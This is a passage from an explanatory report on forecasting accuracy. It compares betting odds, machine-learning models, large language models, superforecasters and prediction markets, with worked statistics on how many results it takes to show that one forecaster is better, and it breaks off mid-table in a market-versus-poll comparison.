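Newer methods have not clearly done better against the market. Shams (2025), in *Accuracy Without Profit*, trained three common machine-learning algorithms on Premier League matches. Each algorithm's 13 inputs were the average odds on the three possible results and ten measures of the teams' form over their last five games. Shams tested the algorithms one season at a time from 2006 to 2021, training them only on earlier seasons.

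| Algorithm | Correct results | Brier score (three outcomes) | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 51.1% | 0.638 | +0.3% |
| LightGBM | 51.8% | 0.609 | −1.1% |
| Random forest | 52.8% | 0.586 | −2.0% |

The least accurate algorithm made the most money. On the three-outcome Brier score, a forecast that gives each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. XGBoost did barely better than that, even though its inputs included the betting odds.

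Shams compared the algorithms' forecasts with the odds using the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the size of two forecasters' errors. The test showed a significant difference, and Shams argues from this that the algorithms had found patterns missing from the odds. But the same result could equally mean that the algorithms were less accurate than the odds.

XGBoost made most of its profits before 2015, with a peak return of 18 percent in 2014. It lost 15 percent in 2017 and 13 percent in 2020. Its accuracy was roughly stable, so Shams concludes that the market had improved, probably because bookmakers had adopted similar methods. That fits the trend Forrest and colleagues found earlier, but single-season returns vary so much that the date of the change is uncertain.

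### Why useful information can still lose money

Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.90 on each side of an even match, so the implied probability is 50 percent. A model gives one side a 60 percent chance. In past matches where the model and the odds differed this much, the side the model rated higher won 52 percent of the time. The model therefore adds information, because 52 percent is a better forecast than 50. But a bet at 1.90 needs a 52.6 percent chance of winning to break even, so betting on that side loses 1.2 cents per dollar on average.

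A bettor who trusts the model completely would make things worse by staking a lot. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for choosing stakes, a bettor stakes the fraction (rp − (1 − p))/r of their money, where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked. If r is 0.90 and p is the model's 60 percent, the stake is 16 percent of the bettor's money. At the true p of 52 percent, the result is negative, so the bettor should not bet.

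Shams's simulation shows the same problem. When XGBoost gave a team a 60 percent chance, the team won only about 49 percent of the time. Fixed $100 bets increased a starting balance of $10,000 to $11,611, but Kelly stakes reduced it to $9,206.

Bettors also tend to choose the matches where their model is most wrong. They bet when its forecast differs from the odds, and a large difference may mean only that the model has left something out. In 2023 Luton Town joined the Premier League for the first time. A model trained on Premier League results had no data on Luton, so an apparent bargain in a Luton match was more likely to come from an error in the model than in the bookmaker's odds.

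Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a general formula for how much an advantage in accuracy is worth. Let p* be the true probabilities, q the market's and p the bettor's. If the odds include no margin and the bettor divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to p, the expected growth in the logarithm of their wealth is

D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p)

where D is the extra log loss that comes from stating the wrong probabilities. The bettor's money therefore grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, and the growth rate is exactly the difference in expected log loss.

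To break even against a bookmaker with an overround of 5.3 percent, a bettor who follows this strategy needs a log loss about 0.05 lower than the market's. That is a large gap in football. In the 90,014 matches mentioned earlier, the log loss of bookmakers' odds was only about 0.10 lower than that of a forecast giving each outcome an equal chance. A bettor who skips most matches can break even with a smaller overall advantage, but must know which matches to skip.

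Bill Benter, who built a computer betting system for horse racing in Hong Kong, dealt with both problems. He combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, which corrected some of the model's errors before he chose a bet. He also staked less than the Kelly formula recommended, in case his estimates were wrong.

### What the market already contains

Bookmakers can use statistical models themselves, and they can also add late team news, compare their prices with competitors' and adjust them when well-informed customers bet. An outside model that loses to the odds may therefore have lost to a similar model with more information.

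The sports broadcaster ESPN publishes a model's probabilities for every NFL game. *Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets*, an analysis of the 285 games of the 2025 season, gives ESPN's model a Brier score of 0.222 (lower is better), compared with 0.210 for the average of seven bookmakers. Polymarket also scored 0.222, but its prices may have been recorded earlier than the bookmakers' closing odds.

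The comparison instead favors the model when its inputs include the odds. The home team's odds influenced Shams's XGBoost model more than any other input. Such a model starts with the market's forecast, so it has to be more accurate than the market to show that it has added anything.

### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the newest statistical forecasters. They can use team news as well as statistics, and many can search the web. Researchers usually test them on future events, because a model's training data may include the results of past ones.

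Three groups tested AI forecasters on the 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) asked four AI systems for probabilities about a day before each match. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with and without web search. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems.

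| Study | Did the AI see the odds? | Best AI | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Could search for them | Brier score 0.471 | 0.469 |
| Schröder and colleagues | Could search for them | Brier score 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Wang and colleagues | Nine systems received available odds; four searched | 70.7% of results correct | 68.3% (BetVictor), 65.4% (Polymarket) |

The first two studies show a tie between the market and the best AI system. Both use the three-outcome Brier score, so a forecast of equal chances would again score 0.667. In Ding and colleagues' data, the market had the best Brier score, but two of the four AI systems had a very slightly better log loss. The market's score differs by 0.03 between the two studies of the same tournament, which is more than ten times the gap between the market and the best AI in either study. The choice of odds and the way each group recorded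 results may therefore affect the scores more than any difference in skill between the market and the best AI.

Wang and colleagues report figures that appear to favor AI, but they warn that the forecasts were made at different times and did not all cover the same matches. The most popular predictions in a group of football fans were right 69.7 percent of the time, one percentage point behind the best of 13 AI systems. The worst system was right 58.6 percent of the time.

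Much of the AI systems' accuracy may come from the odds themselves. Ding and colleagues found that each system's probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. The odds appeared in all of Claude's explanations and 92 percent of ChatGPT's, but in only 12 percent of Gemini's, yet Gemini still gave similar probabilities. Another possible reason for the agreement is that good forecasters with the same public information should reach similar answers.

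Schröder and colleagues' test without web search is a better measure of the models' own forecasting ability. A day before the match, the seven models had an average Brier score of 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. Without current news or odds, their improvement over a forecast of equal chances was still more than three quarters as large as that of the closing odds. Like Goel and colleagues' simple formula, they used general knowledge of the teams' strength to capture most of what is predictable.

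Averaging the models' forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.005 compared with a typical model. The gain was small because the forecasts were so similar, with an average correlation of 0.94.

### What happened when AI systems placed bets

Ding and colleagues also let each system bet up to $100 of imaginary money on each match. Returns ranged from a loss of 18 percent for Claude to a gain of 10 percent for Grok, although the two had almost identical Brier scores. Claude bet against the market's favorite in 58 percent of its bets, compared with 5 percent for Grok. Favorites happened to do well in the tournament, and betting $100 on every favorite would also have gained 10 percent.

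KellyBench was a longer and harder test. Grady and colleagues had five AI models bet through the 2023–24 Premier League season, with detailed statistics and bookmakers' closing odds but no internet access. The models had to write their own forecasting programs and decide how much to stake. Each model went through the season five times.

All five models lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8 percent for GPT-5.4 to 90 percent for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 attempts made a profit. On the bets they placed, every model's probabilities had a worse log loss than the market's, by 0.016 to 0.080, so bad luck and the bookmakers' margin don't fully explain the losses.

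Poor execution made the losses worse. In 22 of the 25 attempts, the model had no general method for newly promoted teams such as Luton. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for calculating Kelly stakes but never used it, and in one attempt it accidentally bet 98 percent of its remaining money on a single match. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 found that it had no advantage and cut its stakes to pennies. These models date from early 2026 or before. The test measured how well they could build and run a betting operation, which is a different skill from giving a probability when asked.

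### Beyond sport

Prophet Arena tests AI models on a wider range of subjects, using events from the Kalshi exchange. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, of which 76 percent were sporting. Every model received the same news and the latest market prices.

GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each ±0.006, so GPT-5's lead is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 had also seen the market price and could have tied the market by repeating it. The comparison left out forecasts made in the last three hours, when the market reacted to news faster than the models did. Betting $1 on every contract according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents per dollar, the best result among the five models the paper features.

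ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions. According to the research organization Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others are generated from databases of events, economic statistics and share prices.

AI systems have improved quickly on this test. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between a system called Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast was no longer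 statistically significant (p = 0.41). The institute says the results are more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to use statistical adjustments to compare them with systems answering different questions in 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

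Matching superforecasters is also different from beating a market. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants' scores with the scores they would have received by copying that price. By August 11, 2026, the test had scored 527 forecasters. Among those with enough finished questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the market price. None had clearly beaten it after Dominus adjusted for the number of forecasters tested, although Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median came close.

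The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems ("bots") with professional forecasters on questions that its own staff write, so these contests do not test either side against a market price. In each of four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots, and three of the results were statistically significant. As of May 2026, professionals were still ahead of individual bots on the site's leaderboard.

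The gap has narrowed since the first of those contests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a bot from the startup Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two humans. That tournament had only about fifty questions, and partway through the summer one Preseen's bot was 40th, which suggests that luck affects a single ranking a good deal.

### Claims of large trading profits

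Some developers say their systems already make a lot of money on prediction markets. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That would require doubling the money about every two weeks.

This is consistent with the scored results because profits and average accuracy measure different things. A benchmark scores a forecaster on every question, including those where the market price is already very accurate. A trader can skip those and look for the few prices that are wrong. Prophet Arena calculated returns from betting on every contract, so the losses do not show that a more selective strategy would fail.

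An AI system can also profit from speed and persistence without being a better forecaster than the best humans. A skilled person might spend hours finding one mispriced contract and be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A program can check hundreds of markets every week. Many of those may be small markets that few people watch, where a price can stay wrong longer than it would before an NFL game.

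People who talk about their profits are also a biased sample. If many developers bet with similar systems, a few will do extremely well partly by chance, and those who lose have little reason to tell anyone. A profit of this size would be hard to explain by luck alone, but it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader earns.

Even a successful system's profits may be hard to repeat. Preseen's founder said he could not multiply his money by the same amount again, because his system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

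## How many results does it take to show that one forecaster is better?

It may take thousands of results to show that one forecaster is better than another, because chance usually affects scores more than skill does. An error of 5 percentage points is large enough to cost a bettor money, but detecting it reliably takes about 3,100 independent events. Comparing forecasters on AI questions is harder still, because many of the outcomes depend on the same rate of progress and so are not independent.

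### From the size of an error to the number of events

Suppose an event has a true chance r. An accurate forecaster says r and a biased one says r + d. If X is the outcome (1 or 0), the biased forecaster's Brier score minus the accurate forecaster's is

(X − r − d)² − (X − r)² = d² − 2d(X − r)

The expected gap is d², the Brier score's penalty for misstating a probability by d. The gap varies from one event to the next with a standard deviation of 2d√(r(1 − r)).

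If r is 0.5 and d is 0.05, the accurate forecaster's expected lead is 0.0025 per event, but the standard deviation is 0.05, 20 times as large. Averaging over n events divides the standard deviation by √n. After 400 events it equals the expected lead, and the biased forecaster still has a 16 percent chance of being ahead.

Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time between equally good forecasters. They also want high power, which is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the expected lead must be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average gap. Solving for n gives

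n ≈ 31.4 × r(1 − r)/d²

For events with a 50 percent chance, the formula gives these results:

| Biased forecaster's error | Independent events needed | NFL regular seasons (272 games each) | Chance that the accurate forecaster leads after one season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19,600 | 72 | 63% |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 11.5 | 80% |
| 10 points | 780 | 2.9 | 95% |

The accurate forecaster will probably lead after one season even if the error is only 5 points. But the lead would be statistically significant only about 13 percent of the time.

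Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It compared a perfect forecaster with others whose probabilities contained random errors. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. A difference that is this hard to detect can still matter a lot to a bettor. At the usual American price of $110 to win $100, someone who knows that a supposedly even bet has a 55 percent chance of winning gains 5 cents per dollar staked, on average.

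In practice nobody knows r, and both forecasters make errors. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a rule that works without knowing r. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of their average Brier gap over n questions is at most δ/√n. If they differ by 10 percentage points on 100 questions, the standard deviation is at most 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is good evidence of a real difference.

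MacKay won a tournament in the University of York's mathematics department to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. He won by 0.002, about a tenth of the margin he estimates would have been convincing. The runner-up simply submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds.

### Comparing forecasters on the same events

The calculation above assumes that both forecasters predict the same events. If they predict different ones, one forecaster can look better just because its events were easier to predict or had fewer upsets.

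Suppose every game has a favorite with a 65 percent chance of winning. One forecaster says 65 percent and another says 70. If both forecast the same games, it takes about 2,900 games to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between them (80 percent power). If they forecast different games, it takes about 71,000 games each. Fewer are needed when the games are the same because an upset hurts both forecasters' scores, so most of its effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other.

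*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing AI models on tests, because it reduces noise without extra testing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the gain depends on the two models' scores being positively correlated. They usually are, since a question hard for one model tends to be hard for others.

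*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 Mini on about 1,500 questions. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini had 0.155. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions at random, GPT-5 had the better score in 99.1 percent of the samples, even though the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two scores overlapped considerably. The published intervals imply that this figure would have been only about 84 percent if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

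The Diebold–Mariano test, which Shams used on Premier League forecasts, is the standard way to compare two forecasters on the same events. It has three steps:

1. For each event, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's.
2. Average these differences.
3. Divide the average by its standard error, an estimate of how much the average would vary by chance.

A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a large sample, and its sign shows which forecaster did better. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) say the test is popular because it is simple and works with many scoring rules, including the Brier score and log loss.

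The standard error must account for correlation between successive differences. If someone forecasts every month what will happen a year later, two consecutive forecasts share eleven months of future news, so one surprise can spoil both. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that the usual correction often produces a negative variance estimate when there are few results. A variance cannot be negative, so the test then gives no usable answer. A short record of year-ahead AI forecasts could easily have this problem.

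### Why a tournament's winner may not be its best forecaster

Comparing many forecasters at once is also difficult because the one with the best score was probably lucky. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestant never won.

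The best contestants in this simulation all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Less accurate contestants did worse on average, but their scores varied more, and there were so many of them that a few scored well because their errors happened to point toward the actual outcomes. For example, if every event has a 50 percent chance, a perfect forecaster's squared errors over 100 questions always add up to 25. Someone who randomly says 40 or 60 percent averages 26 but has about a 15 percent chance of beating 25.

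The result depends on how good the best contestants are. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so luck may be spread less evenly among them.

One solution is to choose the apparent winner on one set of questions and test it on another. For its 2024 contest between AI bots and professional forecasters, Metaculus planned to select a team of the best bots using only questions the professionals had not answered. It would then compare that team with the professionals once, on the remaining questions.

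### When many questions have the same cause

So far, each event has counted as a separate piece of evidence. NFL games are roughly independent, since an upset in Denver has little bearing on a game in Miami. Questions about whether AI will pass several difficult tests by December are much less independent, because if progress is unexpectedly fast, most of the answers may be yes.

If the average correlation between results is c, then n results contain about as much information as

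n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. Survey researchers use the same formula when they interview several people from one household. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 50/10.8, or about 4.6. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c, which here is 5. Even a correlation of 0.001 would limit it to 1,000, well short of the 3,100 needed to detect a 5-point error.

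The correlation that matters is between the gaps in the two forecasters' scores on different questions. If one forecaster gives a higher probability of rapid progress on every question, the gaps are as correlated as the outcomes, and the contest is close to a single bet on the speed of AI progress. If each forecaster gives the higher probability on some questions, much of the correlation cancels out, and the same outcomes are better evidence of who is more skilled.

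AI test results have a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the figure at 79 percent for a different set of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that a single number for each model predicts its scores well, although some models have distinct strengths. Claude models, for example, have tended to be strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics.

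The figures of 0.75 and 0.79 describe how models differ from one another, so they are not estimates of the correlation between AI forecasting questions. Part of the models' common improvement over time is predictable, and only the unexpected part makes forecasters wrong on many questions at once. Still, a correlation of 0.2 is plausible for a set of questions about benchmark scores. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI did better than forecasters expected on all four questions about its performance on benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those four results may provide little more evidence of forecasting skill than one result would.

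Questions about which company will lead a ranking depend less on the overall rate of progress, because models can all improve without changing the order. But if a company releases a model that stays ahead for six months, six monthly questions may all have the same answer because of that one release.

Correlation can also reward overconfidence. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate this with a hidden coin flip that determines whether every other coin in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. A forecaster who doesn't know the result of the hidden flip should say 50 percent every time, for a log loss of 0.69. One who always says two thirds will have an average log loss of about 0.64 if the hidden flip favors heads and 0.87 if it favors tails. One who always says one third will have the reverse. In a long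 enough series, one of these overconfident forecasters will almost certainly win, although saying 50 percent gives the best expected score.

Someone who is certain that AI progress will be fast, or that it will be slow, has the same advantage in a contest about AI. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and collecting new forecasts at the start of each, so that one lucky guess about the world can't decide every result.

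Metaculus tried to correct for correlation by giving related questions less weight. Three questions about whether the same quantity will exceed different thresholds count as 1.5 questions, as the formula above gives for a correlation of 0.5. The weights are partly subjective, and on a provisional leaderboard in September 2024 they moved one bot up from 13th to 6th and another down from 18th to 36th.

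### How to make a test more powerful

The simplest improvement is to ask many questions that will be settled soon. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 varied questions, almost all of which had answers within about three months. Questions about 2035 would take a decade to provide as much evidence. Questions that are settled quickly also let researchers test forecasters in several different periods. But Paleka and colleagues warn that success over a few weeks may not carry over to longer horizons.

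Scoring long-term questions as soon as some of them are settled favors forecasters who give high probabilities of yes. A question about whether AI will do something by 2034 can be answered yes at any time but usually can't be answered no until the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of 100 such questions over ten years, each with a 20 percent chance of yes. About two will be settled in the first year, both as yes, so someone who said 50 percent to everything will look better than someone who correctly said 20 percent. More questions would not remove this bias. Metaculus's solution is to wait until a question's scheduled date before counting an early answer.

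Asking for numbers instead of yes or no also reduces how many results are needed, because a yes-or-no result discards information about how far off a forecast was. In the NFL data that Goel and colleagues studied, the markets' predicted winning margins had a typical error of 13.3 points. If margins follow a bell curve, an error of 5 percentage points in an even game's win probability corresponds to about 1.7 points in the predicted margin. Detecting that error takes about 2,000 games if forecasters predict the margin, compared with 3,100 if they predict only the winner. The advantage is larger when the yes-or-no threshold is far from the expected result. When the threshold is two standard deviations away, detecting a small error takes more than seven times as many results with yes-or-no questions as with numerical ones.

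In AI, too, a forecast of a model's exact benchmark score reveals more about the forecaster's skill than a forecast of whether the score will exceed 90 percent. But benchmark scores are still correlated, since faster progress raises many of them at once.

Every forecaster should also answer the same questions. In the Metaculus contest, one bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when each bot was compared with the professionals on the questions both had answered. The ranks differed partly because the bot gave a 1 percent chance to something that happened, on a question about a music award. The professionals had not forecast that question, so it did not affect the comparison with them.

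Researchers can calculate a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, before any results arrive. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends this for earthquakes, which are so rare that even thousands of forecasts may not show which of two methods is better. In a tournament of 50 independent yes-or-no questions with even chances, a test has only about an 11 percent chance of detecting a 10-point error. If the score gaps on different questions have an average correlation of 0.2, that chance falls to between 5 and 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent chance of falsely finding a difference between equally good forecasters.

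## How does a market combine opinions, and can a poll do it as well?

A market combines opinions through bets, so its price depends on how much each trader stakes as well as what each trader believes. A poll can be just as accurate if it asks for probabilities, gives more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and corrects for averaging making the combined forecast too cautious. In the main experiment on this question, choosing better forecasters improved accuracy more than choosing between a market and a poll.

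### From bets to a price

On an exchange, a trader who thinks a Yes contract is too cheap buys at the lowest offer. The next offer is usually higher, so the price rises until nobody wants to buy more. Traders who think the contract is too expensive push the price down in the same way. Every Yes contract has a matching No contract, so the price settles where people want to hold equal numbers of each.

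The market price depends on how people bet. Suppose three traders have $100 each and put the chance of an event at 20, 30 and 70 percent. If they are risk-neutral, each will bet everything on the side they think is underpriced. The price will be about 33 cents, because the third trader's $100 then buys 300 Yes contracts and the other two traders' $200 buys 300 No contracts at 67 cents. The average belief, however, is 40 percent. If the third trader became certain, the average would rise to 50 percent, but the price would stay the same because that trader has no more money to bet.

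Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed how little such a price reveals about the average belief. In a large market of risk-neutral traders, the share of traders whose belief is above the price must equal the price, provided that wealth is unrelated to belief. At a price of 30 cents, 30 percent of traders think the event has more than a 30 percent chance, and 70 percent think it has less. Two extreme cases fit that description:

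- If 70 percent of traders think the event is impossible and the rest put its chance just above 30 percent, the average belief is about 9 percent.
- If 70 percent of traders put the chance just below 30 percent and the rest are certain the event will happen, the average belief is about 51 percent.

A price p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². The range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25 to 75 percent. At 5 cents it runs only from 0.25 to 9.75 percent.

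Most people would not bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, therefore studied traders with logarithmic utility, for whom doubling their money is worth the same whether they start with $100 or $100,000. These traders choose their stakes by the Kelly criterion. A trader with wealth w and belief q buys

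w(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

At a given price, each trader's demand for Yes contracts rises in a straight line with belief, and negative demand means buying No. Purchases of Yes and No therefore balance only when the price equals the average belief. For the three traders above, that price is 40 cents. The optimist buys 125 Yes contracts, and the other two buy about 83 and 42 No contracts. If the optimist became certain of Yes, the price would rise to 50 cents, the new average.

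Gjerstad proved that this result holds for any distribution of beliefs, as long as wealth is unrelated to belief. Whether beliefs are symmetric matters only for traders who aren't logarithmic. If beliefs are symmetric around their average, traders who are less cautious than logarithmic traders generally produce a price between the average and 50 percent, and more cautious traders produce a price farther from 50 percent than the average is.

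The gap between a market's price and its traders' average belief is usually small, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's example a worst case. When they simulated markets whose traders' beliefs covered a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief, except when traders were risk-neutral. They also examined a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which cost 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 vote. Polls at the time suggested that 62 percent of people thought Bush was more likely to win than his opponent. Across 21 combinations of assumptions about traders, the average belief that fit both the price and the polls was between 54 and 59 percent.

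The economist Alex Tabarrok made a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004). He argued that supporters of prediction markets claim that the price predicts events well, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining opinions predicts better. This is a good reply if the goal is to forecast the event, but someone who cites a price as evidence of what traders think, for example about the pace of AI progress, still needs to know how those traders bet. Manski himself advises caution in applying his formula to real markets.

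### How winners gain influence

When wealth and belief are related, the price set by logarithmic traders is an average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. A trader with $1,000 has ten times the influence of a trader with $100. Betting moves money toward people whose forecasts were better, so wealth is related to skill. If it weren't, weighting by wealth would be a poor way to combine opinions.

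Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock worked out how this happens in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. Each trader's wealth is multiplied by q/p, the trader's belief divided by the price, if the event occurs, and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. In the three-trader example, if the event occurred, the optimist would have $175 and the others $75 and $50. If they then held the same three beliefs about a second event, its price would be 52 cents instead of 40.

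This is the same adjustment that Bayes' law prescribes for someone who starts with three theories and updates their probabilities after seeing the result. It also ensures that, over any series of events, the market's total log loss exceeds that of its best trader by at most ln(1/s), where s is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With 1,000 equally rich traders, the limit is 6.9. Over 1,000 events, the market would be at most 0.007 per event worse than its best trader, without anyone having to identify that trader in advance.

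The proof assumes that traders follow the Kelly criterion exactly, bet on every event and never add or withdraw money. Real exchanges violate all three assumptions. New customers arrive with money they earned elsewhere, and successful traders may cash out. Luck also matters at first. If the event in the example really had a 20 percent chance, the best-informed trader lost half their money when it occurred.

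Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to staking the full amount after moving one's belief partway toward the market price, so a bettor's influence on the price depends on both wealth and confidence. In their simulation of 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price depended too much on recent results and kept fluctuating when it should have settled.

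### Is the crowd accurate, or only a few of its members?

If winners gain influence, a small group could end up setting prices for everyone else. Gomez-Cram argues in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this has happened on Polymarket. Gomez-Cram and three colleagues analyzed 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. About 3 percent of accounts made persistent profits, and their trades produced most of the price movement toward the right answer. The majority of accounts produced most of the trading volume but did not make prices more accurate.

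LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the researchers compared each account's trades with what random trading would have produced. They classed 3.1 percent of accounts as skilled and another 0.1 percent as market makers, who earn money by posting offers. Together the two groups took more than 30 percent of all profits. The rest went to winners whose results could have been luck.

Among so many accounts, some will have impressive records by chance. But 44 percent of the skilled accounts remained skilled in data that the researchers had not used to select them, and few would have done so if the label had reflected only luck. Still, more than half lost the label, so past success is an unreliable guide to future success even in this group.

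Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, are more doubtful about skill. They studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1 percent of profitable users took 76.5 percent of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted whatever price was available. Performance persisted modestly from month to month, but the researchers warn that this may be due to which traders remain in the sample, because people who lose money, for example, may stop trading.

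Concentrated profits alone do not show that a few people make the market accurate. Someone who bets a million dollars can win more than thousands of small bettors combined without knowing more than they do. Gomez-Cram's evidence about price movements is more relevant because it links particular accounts to improvements in the forecast.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined Kalshi's 2024 election markets, where 86 percent of traders were male and half were under 30. Traders' locations helped predict which side they took, but less so among more active traders, and not at all among those with more than 100 trades. Those traders accounted for most of the volume, and the paper found no political bias in prices. On PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, positions followed party registration more closely. Such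 a limit prevents well-informed traders from betting enough to outweigh everyone else.

The less informed majority still matters because its losses pay for the others' research. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) explain in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* that a market of only rational profit-seekers would collapse. Each would take an offer to trade as a sign that the other side knew something, and would refuse it. A market therefore needs people who trade for fun, out of overconfidence or to insure themselves against a loss. Sport attracts plenty of them, but trading on TradeSports fell off quickly as subjects became more specialized, and a contract on whether there would be a Palestinian state by 2005 had little success.

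A market with few informed traders can stay wrong for a long time. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on Manifold, a play-money exchange, in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks. The effect was larger in markets with fewer traders.

### Combining answers without a market

A prediction poll asks people for probabilities, combines their answers with a formula and scores each person once the outcome is known. An opinion poll, by contrast, asks people what they want or how they will vote. The simplest formula for a prediction poll is the average, which combines forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 percent into 70 percent.

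Another common method averages the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the forecasts to log-odds, which gives 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39.
2. Average them, which gives 0.88.
3. Convert the average back to a probability, which gives 71 percent.

Extremizing multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, an average of 0.88 becomes 1.32, or a probability of 79 percent. The formula pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ) makes the same adjustment directly to a combined probability p, where a is the factor.

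It can make sense for the combined forecast to be almost as confident as the most confident person, because each person may have only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start at 50 percent, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that on its own justifies 70 percent. Someone who had all three pieces should say 93 percent, which corresponds to an extremizing factor of 3. If all three people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70 percent and the factor should be 1. Random errors are another reason to extremize, because someone who believes an event is 95 percent likely has much more room to err downward than upward.

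The right factor has to come from past results, because nobody can directly observe how much evidence people share. A factor that is too large makes forecasts worse. In the example, moving from 71 to 79 percent improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 75 percent of the time.

Averaging log-odds is also sensitive to extreme answers. If a fourth person said 1 percent, the ordinary average would fall to 53 percent, but the log-odds method would give 38 percent. An answer of exactly 0 or 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so one careless participant could determine the result unless the formula caps extreme answers.

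### Markets and polls on the same questions

In the 2003 NFL contest described earlier, both exchanges beat the average of the contestants' forecasts, but that average counted every missing answer as 50 percent. *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) analyzed 210 games from the same season and left out missing answers.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| NewsFutures | 0.211 |
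| TradeSports | 0.212 |
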